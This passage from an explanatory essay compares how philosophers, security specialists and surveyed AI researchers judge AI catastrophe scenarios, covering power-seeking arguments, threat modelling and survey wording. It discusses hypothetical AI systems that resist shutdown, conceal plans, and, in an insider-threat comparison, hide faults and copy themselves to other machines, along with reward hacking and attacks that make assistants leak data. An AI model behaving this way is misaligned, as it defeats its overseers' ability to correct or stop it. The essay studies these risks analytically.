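| Four, equally likely | 0.50 | 29% |

Gallow gives the same three percentages in his own illustration. So Sia is somewhat biased towards acts that leave less to chance, but these are not obviously the things on Bostrom's list. Becoming more intelligent, for example, may leave more to chance, because Sia can't know what it will choose afterwards.

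Gallow finds two more biases in decisions with several stages. One is towards keeping the same desires, as Bostrom expected, and the other is towards acts that leave more choices open later. He finds no bias towards survival, intelligence, technology or resources as such. He argues that the biases support Bostrom's conclusion only weakly, if at all.

A defender could reply that Sia is likely to acquire resources if most of the available options involve doing so. Suppose Sia has ten options that leave the same amount to chance, and nine of them involve acquiring resources. Each option has a 10% chance of being chosen, so there is a 90% chance that Sia acquires resources. We can't tell from Gallow's model how common such decisions are. He acknowledges that he knows of no natural way to assign probabilities to all the decisions an agent might face.

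Another possible reply is that nobody will build an agent with random desires. Companies train AI systems to make money, write software or keep data centres running, and more resources and continued operation help with many such tasks, so instrumental convergence could be more likely for trained systems than for Sia. But anyone who argues this way no longer claims that instrumental convergence holds almost whatever the system's goals. Their argument depends on how training affects those goals, which researchers can investigate by experiment.

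Gallow, a philosopher, would probably welcome this, because he writes that the dangers of AI "are not easily identified from the armchair" and calls for more careful empirical work. Steinhardt, by contrast, is a machine-learning researcher who asks his colleagues to take thought experiments more seriously. "Engineering" and "Philosophy" describe ways of reasoning, and a person's department is an imperfect guide to which one they use.

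### Other philosophers who know the argument

Some alignment researchers have tried to prove versions of instrumental convergence mathematically. The basic idea is to count options. Suppose a system can either accept being shut down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and later choose among nine others. If each of the ten outcomes is equally likely to be the system's favourite, there is a 90% chance that it will prefer to stay on. Researchers who define power as having more options can describe this as a tendency to seek power.

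The example supports the claim that a system would prefer to stay on, since a system that is off makes no more choices. It is much weaker evidence that the system would try to control people. Gallow adds that more options are not always better even for the agent, since choosing among them takes effort and people with fewer options may resent those with more.

David Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, argues that the leading power-seeking theorems face five challenges. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he argues that the wider argument that AI systems will seek power and disempower humanity needs a strong version of instrumental convergence, and that none of the leading defences establishes one. Showing that many agents have some reason to want a little more computing power, for example, would not be enough.

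Alex Turner, who proved some of the theorems, has qualified his early claims about them. In *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, he writes that one of the relationships he had shown between power and instrumental convergence was "a bit tautological", because both sides of the equation depended on the same variable. This gap lowered his confidence in the proof much more than in the idea. He still thought there was a good chance that a general theorem exists, and that reasoning about tic-tac-toe gave a strong conceptual argument for it.

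Other philosophers object on different grounds. Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that Bostrom needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, such as making it more likely to be achieved, and that the existing accounts do not support his conclusion about dangerous AI. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) denies that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. Yet goal preservation is the one item on Bostrom's list for which Gallow found support. Both could be right, because an agent can be more likely to do something that rationality doesn't require.

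The knowledge explanation can't account for these philosophers' scepticism, because they have heard the arguments. Gallow wrote a draft of *Instrumental Convergence?* as part of a philosophy fellowship at the Center for AI Safety. Southan, Ward and Semler belonged to the same reading group, and their paper came out of a project involving the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford, which also published Thorstad's 2024 paper.

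But they are not a representative sample of philosophers. Someone who finds Bostrom's argument convincing has little reason to write a paper saying so, whereas a new objection may be publishable. Philosophers can also reject an argument without rejecting its conclusion. Gallow, for example, allows that the biases he found may give reasons to worry about superintelligence.

No survey seems to have asked enough philosophers how plausible they find these scenarios. The surveys by Müller and Bostrom and by Bo and colleagues included too few. Published papers show what objections philosophers have raised, but not how many accept them.

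### Decisive and accumulative risk

A philosopher who rejects instrumental convergence can still believe that AI threatens humanity's future. In 2025 the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguished decisive from accumulative existential risk. A decisive risk leads to catastrophe through an abrupt, overwhelming event, such as a superintelligent system taking control. An accumulative risk does so through many smaller harms that interact and gradually weaken society until it cannot recover from a shock.

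For example, AI-generated propaganda might undermine trust in elections, a few companies might gain ownership of most of the economy, and electricity grids might come to depend on the same flawed software. A cyberattack that a healthier society would have survived could then cause a permanent collapse. This scenario is mainly structural, although the attack itself is misuse.

Accumulative scenarios can appeal to philosophers who distrust arguments about superintelligence, because the scenarios don't assume that an AI system has goals of its own or that it is likely to pursue something because it would be useful to have. Researchers can also study many of the smaller harms now, which gives engineers something to measure.

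However, evidence of the individual harms is not enough to show that they would accumulate into a catastrophe. The harms would also have to reinforce each other faster than institutions can adapt, and the damage would have to be permanent. Nobody has observed either, so the last steps of this scenario also depend on argument.

The two types of scenario can also overlap. Euan McLean interviewed safety specialists for *Big Picture AI Safety* in 2023 and early 2024. One of them, the AI researcher David Krueger, said that the fundamental problem is humanity's failure to coordinate, which he compared to climate change. But he expected that failure to end in something like an out-of-control superintelligence. His scenario has a structural cause and a decisive ending, so a survey that allowed only one category would misrepresent it.

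Of the 17 specialists, seven accepted the story of a takeover by misaligned AI to some degree and two explicitly rejected it. McLean did not cover every topic in every interview, so the other eight were not necessarily undecided. He also chose participants partly for their diversity of opinion, and nobody was available from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers are known for their pessimism. Some specialists emphasised structural threats such as extreme inequality and the collapse of institutions. Some said the AI safety movement had made the mistake of relying too much on theoretical arguments, so insiders as well as outsiders have doubts about the Philosophy approach.

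### How far safety researchers disagreed in 2021

An older survey suggests that employers may matter as much as disciplines. In May 2021 Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied (about 38%). He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been for each of two reasons:

- **Too little research:** humanity does not do enough technical AI safety research. The median answer was 20% and the mean about 30%.
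- **Unintended behaviour:** AI systems do not do what the people deploying them wanted or intended. The median was 30% and the mean about 40%.

Bensinger later compared answers about unintended behaviour by employer.

| Respondents | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 80% | 70% |
| OpenAI | 21% | 26% |
| No employer given | 45% | 35% |
| Everyone except MIRI and those who gave no employer | 28% | 26% |

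The average at MIRI was almost four times that at OpenAI, about the same as the largest ratio between Müller and Bostrom's groups. But only five respondents named MIRI as their employer, so one or two different answers would have changed its average a lot. Without those five, the overall mean would fall from about 40% to about 35%. The figures also can't show whether working at MIRI makes people more worried or worried people go to work there.

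The split between technical and strategy researchers is even harder to assess. Bensinger plotted the two groups separately but gave no averages for them. He reported how many researchers at MIRI, OpenAI and three other organisations saw more than a 10% chance that too little research would make the future much worse. Among those who worked on technical safety, 10 out of 15 did. Including the researchers who worked only on strategy, the count was 11 out of 19, which implies that one of the four strategy researchers did. A difference this large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time.

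The total of 11 out of 19, or 58%, also surprised Bensinger. In 2017 he had predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at these organisations would give more than 10% to a similar claim. He thought the field had probably changed since then, but also that the result cast some doubt on his prediction.

He warned that people's views might have affected whether they replied. Some respondents might also have been influenced by a recent online discussion of the subject, or by knowing that the person asking worked at MIRI and considered the risk high. Many said their probabilities were uncertain or unstable.

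The August 2020 survey of safety and governance researchers gives some support to these worries. Its median estimate for the overall probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI was 10%, a third of the median for unintended behaviour in Bensinger's survey. The 2020 question also covered misuse, so the answers should have been higher if the two groups held the same views. One of the 2020 survey's organisers thought the gap probably had several causes, including chance, the wording and the number of respondents from MIRI. Among respondents who named an employer, 5 out of 27 in Bensinger's survey worked at MIRI, compared with 1 out of 43 in the 2020 survey.

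Both surveys show how much specialists disagreed before ChatGPT, but not what they believe now. Some of the disagreement may have come from how respondents interpreted the questions. One of Bensinger's respondents gave a 50% probability to a much worse future because of unintended behaviour, but added that it would be more like 15% on the most plausible narrow reading of the question.

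## How security specialists judge failure scenarios

Computer security specialists judge failure scenarios by threat modelling, whereas a philosopher who doubts a scenario can look for its weakest premise. The specialists ask who might attack a system, what the attacker wants, what the attacker knows and can do, and what resources the attack would require. They will find a scenario implausible if nobody has both the motive and the means, even when the system has an obvious flaw. A scenario in which a capable attacker has a good reason to try can seem plausible to them even though the system has never failed.

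*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) explains that any attack will succeed with enough resources, so a defence can only increase the resources needed. Real attackers choose the method that gets them what they want with the fewest resources, and defenders prepare for the attacks they think most likely.

Suppose a company's customer list is worth €50,000 to a rival, who can try to steal it in one of two ways.

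| Method | Cost | Chance of success | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sophisticated attack on the company's AI system | €20,000 | 40% | €0 |
| A deceptive email to an employee | €500 | 10% | €4,500 |

The expected gain is the chance of success times €50,000, minus the cost. The sophisticated attack on the AI system is four times as likely to work, but the rival would do better to send the email. A security specialist could therefore accept every technical claim about the sophisticated attack and still not expect anyone to try it. But this judgement can go out of date quickly. If new tools cut the cost of the sophisticated attack to €2,000, its expected gain would rise to €18,000, and the rival should switch to it.

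### An AI assistant that leaks confidential data

Suppose a company puts an AI assistant on its website to answer customers' questions. The assistant draws on internal documents, some of which contain confidential prices and personal data. In the failure scenario, the assistant reveals this information.

A machine-learning engineer would probably start by measuring how often the assistant reveals confidential information. If it does so twice in a test of 10,000 typical questions, the failure rate is 0.02%. That may be a big improvement on the previous version, and further training might reduce it again.

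A security specialist would be more interested in the two questions that caused the leaks. Ordinary customers will hardly ever ask either of them, but an opponent can search for them. Someone who sends 5,000 varied questions, each with a 0.02% chance of causing a leak, has about a 63% chance of getting at least one. Someone who learns from the assistant's answers may need far fewer. A single leak may be enough, because the company can't take the information back. The specialist therefore cares about the worst answer an opponent can find, and the average is a poor guide to that.

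Machine-learning researchers often report averages even when they study attacks. In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) describe the usual standard, under which a model is robust if it correctly classifies a certain percentage of test items altered to fool it. They think it is unclear how this standard applies to models in real use.

Security specialists also have a historical reason to distrust good test results. In a position paper, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers spent much of the past decade improving their scores without rigorous, standardised evaluation. Many of the resulting defences seemed effective, but later evaluations showed that most were flawed. They warn that research on language models could go the same way. Fixing every leak found so far may therefore reassure an engineer much more than a security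 specialist, who would expect an opponent to keep looking for others.

The specialist won't always be the more worried of the two. Suppose the company has a second assistant that leaks once in every 50 questions, 100 times as often as the first. Only six finance employees can use it, and they are already allowed to read all the documents. The specialist may consider this assistant safer than the first, because none of its users would gain anything from a leak.

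### Who worries about attacks on AI

People who know about machine-learning security seem to take attacks more seriously. The largest study of this, *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022), surveyed 139 practitioners, many of them from online machine-learning communities. Of these, 82% reported knowledge of machine learning and 34.5% knowledge of security. They read short descriptions of attacks, such as tampering with a model's training data or copying the model, and rated how relevant each one was.

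The 40 people who said they knew about attacks on machine learning rated all the real attacks higher than the other 99 did. Grosse and colleagues had also made up a threat, in which a pattern in the training data deletes the model after training. Some participants rated it highly, but the knowledgeable group did not rate it significantly higher than the others did. This suggests that the group's concern about the real attacks was more than a general tendency to worry. As with Field's correlation, though, knowledge may not have caused the concern, and Grosse and colleagues compare the relationship to a chicken-and-egg problem.

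The 15 participants from IT security companies rated three of the five real attacks as more relevant than other participants did (p = .002, .02 and .026). Only the smallest of these p-values would remain significant after a strict correction for five tests. The difference may also reflect how relevant such attacks are to security companies rather than participants' standards of evidence, because criminals have an obvious reason to try to fool software that detects malware. The comparison also groups people by employer, and an employee of a security company can be a machine-learning engineer.

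The 24 participants (17%) who said that someone had got round one of their AI systems were not significantly more concerned about any of the attacks than the other participants. Only five of the 24 described an attack on machine learning itself. The rest reported data breaches or ordinary security problems, or gave too little detail to tell. Two of the five cases involved self-driving vehicles, and the participants who reported them doubted that anyone had caused the errors intentionally. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how a real attack on a model would affect someone's views.

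A more recent survey has a similar result but is far too small to settle the matter. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, questioned 12 professionals recruited through a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity and a university's alumni network. They conclude that concern about attacks on machine learning is related to a background in security but not to one in machine learning. The two tests for security gave p-values of .017 and .035, and the two for machine learning gave .056 and .101. The difference between .035 and .056 is negligible. Ten of the 12 had also worked with machine learning, which leaves only two for comparison.

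Kakkad and colleagues also asked 15 students to try two exercises, one of which was to mislead a fictional bakery's chatbot. Afterwards, more of them disagreed with the statement that machine learning and security are unrelated. Practical experience may have made the connection more obvious, but the study had no control group, and the researchers had advertised for people who were already enthusiastic about security.

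### How practitioners dismiss attacks

Many people who build machine-learning systems have never come across the idea of attacks on them. In *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers, recruited mainly through a freelancing site without mentioning security. Nearly half did not know about attacks on machine learning, and only one had put a defence in place. One participant said, "I consider computer science and cybersecurity completely separate fields." Their employers' security courses covered topics such as passwords and phishing.

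The exception was a defence contractor, the only participant who reported having colleagues with expertise in both areas. The contractor said their team saw such attacks "all the time", but that the idea "sounds like a boogeyman" to many engineers.

These interviews partly support the knowledge explanation. Some participants wanted to learn more after the interviewer explained that people can attack models, which suggests that they lacked information. Others still thought the subject was outside their expertise. Someone can accept that an attack is possible but ignore it because it is another team's job, so inaction is not good evidence of disbelief.

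Practitioners who consider a particular attack often dismiss it for reasons a security specialist might give. Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2021), in *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*, interviewed 15 people at European companies with fewer than 200 employees. They asked participants to draw one of their machine-learning projects and mark where someone might attack it. Seven doubted that real attackers had the motivation or ability to carry out such attacks. One found it hard to imagine "what an attacker might gain from deploying such attacks". Participants did not tend to doubt ordinary security threats, such as someone stealing the passwords to a server.

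The replies to Grosse and colleagues were similar. Respondents who called tampering with training data irrelevant most often said that outsiders couldn't get at the data (14 replies), and others expressed doubts about the attacker (eight replies). These reasons concern means and motive, so security specialists are not the only people who do threat modelling in this loose sense. Security specialists and engineers may differ more in how far they trust their answers. If an engineer says that nobody outside the company can reach the training data, a security specialist may want to hire someone to test that claim.

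Security staff can also be wrong about machine learning. For *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed staff at 28 organisations, ten of them in cybersecurity. At each one they spoke to the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security, sometimes the same person. One security analyst said that attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic" compared with malware and deceptive emails. Only six of the organisations were ready to assign staff to the problem. Many analysts wrongly assumed that popular machine-learning software was already secure against such attacks, perhaps because large companies such as Google and Facebook had released it. The same assumption may be sensible for ordinary software.

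People who work in security don't always agree either. In the study by Bieringer and colleagues, one participant who worked in cybersecurity designed systems with known attacks in mind and thought perfect security was impossible. Another in the same field couldn't imagine how one of the attacks would apply in real life.

These studies are now mainly of historical interest. All but the one by Mink and colleagues came out before ChatGPT, and their participants mostly worked on systems that classify or predict, such as sales forecasts and medical image analysis. Engineers whose products talk to the public have more reason to think about attackers than those who forecast sales. Attitudes may already have been changing by 2022, since Grosse and colleagues could not confirm that practitioners generally saw the attacks as futuristic.

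### Scepticism within the security field

Some experts on attacks against machine learning think the attacks studied in academia are unrealistic. When Grosse presented survey results at a research seminar on machine-learning security in July 2022, several participants from industry remarked that "real attackers guess". Apruzzese and colleagues then looked for evidence that real attackers use gradients, which measure how small changes to an input would affect a model's output.

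They found no such case in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures. A cybersecurity company also gave them data from a deep learning system that recognises phishing sites, which are fake web pages used to trick people into revealing passwords and other information. In July 2022 the system could not confidently classify some 9,000 pages. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data. The researchers examined a small number of the others and found techniques known for decades.

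A review of the 1,549 papers that four leading security conferences accepted between 2019 and 2021 found 88 about attacks on machine learning or defences against them. Only three of the 88 gave a cost in money, and none took account of human effort. Researchers usually measure an attack's efficiency by the number of queries the attacker sends, which can be misleading. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector, the winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team used 608. But the third-placed team submitted its solution first and the winners submitted theirs last, so a criminal in a hurry might prefer the third-placed team's method.

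Another criticism is that a model is usually only one part of a larger system. Facebook's spam detection, for example, has several layers that combine machine learning with other techniques, and an attacker has to get past all of them. If each of three layers independently stopped 80% of attacks, only 0.2³ = 0.8% would get through. A researcher who tested one layer alone would see 20% succeed and could greatly overestimate the danger. The layers may not be independent, though, since an attacker who gets past one may know how to get past the next.

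Security training can make a person more or less sceptical of a scenario. An engineer may dismiss a sophisticated attack because they have never heard of it, while an experienced specialist may dismiss it because they know an easier way to get the same result. Both would tick "irrelevant" on a survey. Concern could rise when people first learn about an attack and fall again when they learn how criminals work. A single correlation between knowledge and concern would hide this pattern.

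On whether real attackers compute gradients, Apruzzese and colleagues write in their slides, "We cannot prove it (yet)". They also stress that the papers they criticise still have significant findings. A lack of reported cases is weak evidence if few people are looking for attacks. None of the 21 practitioners Mink and colleagues interviewed said they monitored their models for attacks, and Siva Kumar and colleagues found that most security engineers had no means of detecting them.

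Sceptical security specialists still take some attacks on AI seriously. Apruzzese and colleagues write that abundant evidence shows real attackers defeating machine-learning systems with simple tactics. Mink and colleagues mention a compatible case, in which attackers got past the facial recognition of the financial company Ant Group. The dispute is mainly about how sophisticated a realistic attacker would be.

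The argument was still influential in 2026. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on software that detects network intruders, cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the point that there is no concrete evidence of real intruders using gradients to avoid detection. It adds that most defences against such attacks are expensive and achieve little in this area. However, its citation of the earlier work is not independent evidence that attackers' habits have stayed the same.

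### When the AI system is the possible attacker

Loss-of-control scenarios fit poorly into threat modelling because they don't need a human attacker. One response is to classify them as something other than security problems. Siva Kumar and colleagues limited their study to failures caused by a malicious attacker. They left out what they called "broader safety failures", such as reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend. Limiting the study's scope in this way doesn't show that they thought such failures implausible. But a specialist used to this division might see the data-centre system's hiding of faults as a bug for the engineers to fix, and not ask what else the system could do.

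Security specialists can instead treat the AI system itself as the adversary. The closest comparison is with an insider, someone who has legitimate access but whose aims conflict with the employer's.

| Question | A dishonest employee | The data-centre system |
|---|---|---|
| What does the insider want? | Money | A high score for keeping the data centres running |
| What can the insider do? | Use the access that comes with the job | Hide faults and copy itself to other machines |
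| What does getting caught cost? | The job, and perhaps a prison sentence | Engineers may retrain the system or shut it down |

Companies limit what employees can do on their own without assuming most are thieves. Similarly, a specialist could recommend strict limits on the data-centre system while thinking the story unlikely. This person could then seem much more worried in a survey that asked which precautions to take than in one that asked for a probability.

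The comparison is weakest on motive. Companies know from experience that some employees steal, but researchers disagree about whether training would give an AI system goals it had reason to hide. Security specialists can reasonably assume a hostile system when designing safeguards, but that assumption is not evidence that the system will be hostile. Observed behaviour could help answer the question, and both sides now also argue about incidents with AI agents in 2026.

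Security specialists could take either side of the dispute about loss of control, depending on which of their habits they apply. If they look for the worst case, they will reason much like Christiano in his failure stories. But if they weigh the effort and resources an attack would take, they may agree with Gallow that trying to gain something useful isn't always worth the risk.

The studies of machine-learning security can't show which habit is more common when specialists think about loss of control, because they were about people attacking AI systems. The surveys by Field, by Bo and colleagues and by Murphy and colleagues can't show this either, because they don't give separate results for security specialists. Gates's interviews are slightly more relevant, but their near-term safety category combined security researchers with several other groups.

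## How the wording of a question changes which scenarios researchers report

A question about an "AI catastrophe" leaves respondents to decide what the catastrophe is. A security specialist may imagine an attacker, while an alignment theorist may imagine a system that resists correction. They can give different answers without disagreeing about how plausible either scenario is.

Two large surveys of AI researchers show how much the question can affect the answers. When O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London asked researchers for their top worry, about 3% named existential risk. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, instead asks AI authors for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The median estimate was 5% in its 2023 survey and 10% in the next one.

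The current figures come from that later survey, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026, so they are already fairly old. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results, says that 1,489 people answered some version of the extinction question and gave an average probability of 18.2%. About half (51%) put the probability at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more.

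### How 3% and 10% can describe the same people

The 3% is a share of researchers, while the 10% is the probability that a typical researcher gives. Both figures can be right because a researcher's top worry may be a smaller harm that seems closer and more certain, such as fake videos that distort an election.

A hundred researchers could reproduce the main results of both surveys. The probabilities in the example below roughly match the 2024 results. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives the quartiles of those results as 1%, 10% and 25%. The numbers in the last column are invented so that they add up to 3%.

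| Researchers | Probability of extinction or similar | Number who name existential risk as their top worry |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1% | 0 |
| 24 | 5% | 0 |
| 25 | 10% | 0 |
| 26 | 25% or more | 3 |

The median is 10%, yet 97 of the 100 name another worry.

The bottom row is harder to explain. For the whole group to average 18.2%, the 26 most worried researchers must average about 55%. Even if everyone else gave the highest answer the quartiles allow, those 26 would still need to average about 36%. It would be odd for someone to think such a catastrophe is more likely than not and still say that fake videos worry them most.

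The surveys reached different samples of researchers, which may explain part of this difference. How O'Donovan and colleagues sorted the replies may explain more, because many of their categories are causes of harm, whereas AI Impacts asked about an outcome. A researcher who expects terrorists to use AI to make a devastating pathogen could give that outcome a probability of 50% in the AI Impacts survey. In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, the same researcher might write "terrorists using it" and be counted under malicious use rather than existential risk. The share of researchers whose top worry could end in a catastrophe on that scale is therefore probably higher than 3%.

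An open question also makes every scenario look less worrying than a rating question does. AI Impacts asked respondents in 2024 how much concern various scenarios deserve over the next 30 years, and some of those scenarios roughly match categories in the London survey.

| Scenario | Top worry (O'Donovan and colleagues) | Deserves substantial or extreme concern (AI Impacts) |
|---|---|---|
| False information, such as deepfakes | 8.8% | 83% |
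| Manipulation of people or public opinion | 1.9% | 77% |
| Inequality | 3.8% | about 70% |
| AI with the wrong goals, or beyond control | 4.0% | 46% |

The rating is about nine times the open answer for false information, 12 times for AI with the wrong goals, 18 times for inequality and 40 times for manipulation. If AI Impacts' methods had inflated concern about loss of control in particular, the ratio for AI with the wrong goals should be among the largest, but it is the second smallest. This comparison is rough because the categories don't match exactly.

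O'Donovan and colleagues conclude from the replies that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology" rather than a potential superintelligence. The 3% is weak evidence for this on its own, because they sorted the replies into about 50 categories, and even the largest, malicious use, got only 10.6%. The average category got less than 3%, and existential risk came 16th. The nearly 25% of replies that mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use are better evidence, since all of these are about what people do with AI. Both surveys also found more concern about false information than about loss of control.

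Researchers in both surveys were mostly positive about AI. In London's sample, 87% thought the benefits outweighed or balanced the risks. In AI Impacts' 2023 sample, 68% thought machines able to do everything better than people were more likely to have good effects than bad. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. A journalist could accurately describe one of them as an optimist or as someone who thinks AI might destroy humanity.

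### Four ways to ask about extinction

AI Impacts gives each respondent one of three versions of its main extinction question, chosen at random. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, this helps to show whether small changes in wording affect the answers. The outcome is the same in all three versions, but the cause or the time limit differs. A separate question asks everyone about high-level machine intelligence, which means machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. It asks how good or bad this will be for humans and gives human extinction as an example of an extremely bad outcome.

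| What respondents judged | Median in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause extinction or similar | 5% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems causes it | 10% |
| Future AI advances cause it within the next 100 years | 5% |
| High-level machine intelligence is extremely bad for humans | 5% |

The 10% is surprising because people's inability to control AI is one way AI advances could wipe out humanity, and the specific event cannot be more probable than the general one. Each person answered only one version, so no individual necessarily contradicted themselves. But random assignment should give the groups similar beliefs, so the wording probably caused the difference.

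One possible reason is that naming a cause makes the catastrophe easier to imagine. People often judge a specific story to be more likely than the broad category it belongs to. Some respondents may also have misread the question as asking what would happen *if* people could not control advanced AI. Someone who sees a 20% chance of losing control, and a 50% chance of extinction if that happens, should answer 10% (0.20 × 0.50), but would answer 50% if they misread the question this way.

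The medians make this effect look larger than it is. Many people answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when fairly few people answer differently. According to a passage of the 2023 paper quoted by IFLScience, the share of respondents with estimates of around 10% or more ranged from 41.2% to 51.4% across the three versions, a difference of about ten percentage points. With at least 650 or so people in each group, chance would produce a difference that large less than once in a thousand times.

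The same caution applies to the rise in the overall median from 5% to 10% between 2023 and 2024. In the later survey, answers to the general version averaged 18.3%, and answers to all three versions together averaged 18.2%. The other two must therefore also have averaged about 18% between them, although one could have been higher and the other lower.

Wording had a much larger effect on forecasts of progress. The 2024 respondents gave high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do every task, a 50% chance of arriving by 2042. When AI Impacts asked when machines would be able to do every occupation, the date for a 50% chance was 2098. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the dates are 56 years apart.

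The answer format may matter even more. In 2023, Karger and colleagues told some respondents about unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked them for the probability of extinction in the form "1 in X". Their answers were nearly a million times lower than the usual ones, a reduction that would turn 5% into about 1 in 20 million.

Grace doubts that this undermines her results. She points out that someone who believes the chance is 0.0001%, but feels obliged to give a whole number, would naturally put 0% or 1%, not 5%. She knows of only one study that has found such an effect, and says nobody has shown that the lower answers are more accurate. These are good replies to the claim that 5% is a rounding error, but they don't show that 5% is a settled belief, since a person with no firm view could give either answer depending on how the question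 was worded.

AI Impacts also didn't tell respondents whether to assume that people would try to prevent the catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues asked their experts about each risk with and without countermeasures. Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years. With pragmatic countermeasures, only five risks remained above 10%. Two researchers who agree about the technology could give very different answers to the extinction question if one assumes that governments will act and the other assumes they won't.

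### Which objections the data can test

Some critics think AI Impacts' questions push researchers towards alarming answers. Thomas Dietterich, who read the 2023 questions and declined to take part, objected to the ones that required respondents to assume somebody will build high-level machine intelligence. If this assumption inflates estimates of catastrophe, respondents should give higher estimates when a question includes it.

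The 2023 results don't support that part of Dietterich's objection. The question about how good or bad high-level machine intelligence will be presupposes that it will arrive, whereas the three versions of the extinction question refer only to future AI advances or systems. Yet only 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, a smaller share than for any of the extinction versions. The questions differ in other ways too, so this isn't a clean test.

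Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He told Scientific American that it emphasised "baseless speculation about human extinction without specifying by which mechanism". He also complained that the survey didn't make clear what the imagined AI could do or when people would build it.

Vagueness doesn't seem to have produced the high estimates, since more specific questions didn't lower them. The version that named a cause had a higher median than the general one, and the version with a time limit had the same median as the general one. But van Erven is right that vagueness makes the estimates hard to interpret. AI Impacts accepts that it isn't clear which extremely bad outcomes respondents have in mind, and reports that some wrote about outcomes other than extinction. It also suggests that respondents may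 think of different causes when asked about "extinction" than when asked about "disempowerment".

Grace replied to the critics that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask them. This is a good reason to ask for the probability, but it doesn't answer van Erven's complaint about the mechanism, because a survey could also ask respondents what they were imagining.

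Van Erven also called vague talk of extinction a smokescreen for more urgent problems. Grace thinks the various concerns "all add together as an emphasis to be careful". AI Impacts also asked about other problems in its 2023 survey, and at least a third of respondents thought each of the eleven scenarios listed deserved substantial or extreme concern. It is reasonable to ask whether news about extinction distracts politicians from the other problems, but a survey of researchers can't settle that.

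Dietterich also doubted that most respondents carry out a careful risk analysis, and the 2023 data give some support for this. Respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 5% for extinction or similar, the same as the whole sample. This is good evidence for Grace's point that people with a special interest in AI risk did not produce the result. But the "very little" group included people who couldn't remember ever thinking about the subject, so a careful analysis is clearly not necessary to arrive at 5%.

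AI Impacts' data may also allow a partial test of Dietterich's broadest complaint, that many of the questions come from an existential-risk perspective. A random half of the 2023 respondents considered everyday dangers, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey first mentioned extinction. If the perspective of the earlier questions matters, that half should give lower probabilities than the other half on the extinction question at the end. Anyone with the anonymised data could check this.

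O'Donovan and colleagues make a related objection, that asking experts for probabilities reveals very little about the diversity of their views. This isn't quite fair, because in 2024 a quarter of respondents gave 1% or less and a quarter gave 25% or more. The objection is stronger for the kinds of risk people care about, which a single probability doesn't show.

### When wording creates a gap between fields

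Even a badly worded question creates no gap between fields if it affects all of them equally. Wording can explain a gap only if members of different fields react to it differently. (The exception is when each field gets a different question, as happens when someone compares separate surveys.)

Two invented cases show the difference. In both, a random half of the researchers in each field read a question that doesn't specify a cause, and the other half read a version that names loss of control as the cause.

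| | No cause given | Loss of control named | Effect of naming it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: alignment theorists | 12% | 17% | +5 points |
| Case 1: engineers | 6% | 11% | +5 points |
| Case 2: alignment theorists | 12% | 12% | none |
| Case 2: engineers | 6% | 11% | +5 points |

If naming loss of control in the question shifts theorists' and engineers' answers equally, the gap between them stays at six points. The wording then greatly affects estimates of how worried researchers are, but it doesn't explain why theorists are more worried than engineers. If the gap instead falls from six points to one, most of it came from how each field interpreted the vague question. Theorists already had loss of control in mind when they read it, while engineers thought of it only when the survey mentioned it.

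Statisticians call this an interaction between wording and field, and measure it as a difference between two gaps:

*interaction = gap with one wording − gap with the other wording*

The interaction is 6 − 6 = 0 points in the first case and 6 − 1 = 5 points in the second. But the result can depend on the scale. In the first case, the theorists' estimate is twice the engineers' with the vague wording and about one and a half times theirs with the specific wording, so an analyst who compared ratios would find an interaction there too. Researchers should therefore choose the scale before they see the data.

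Even the version of AI Impacts' question that names a cause leaves much of the scenario unspecified. Suppose four researchers read the phrase "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", and each thinks of AI systems that run electricity grids and other essential services.

- The machine-learning engineer has often seen models fail in unfamiliar conditions, and imagines an error that spreads too fast for anyone to correct.
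- The security specialist imagines attackers who take over the systems and lock the operators out.
- The alignment theorist imagines systems that conceal their plans and resist shutdown.
- The governance researcher imagines governments that could turn the systems off but never do, because they would fall behind their rivals.

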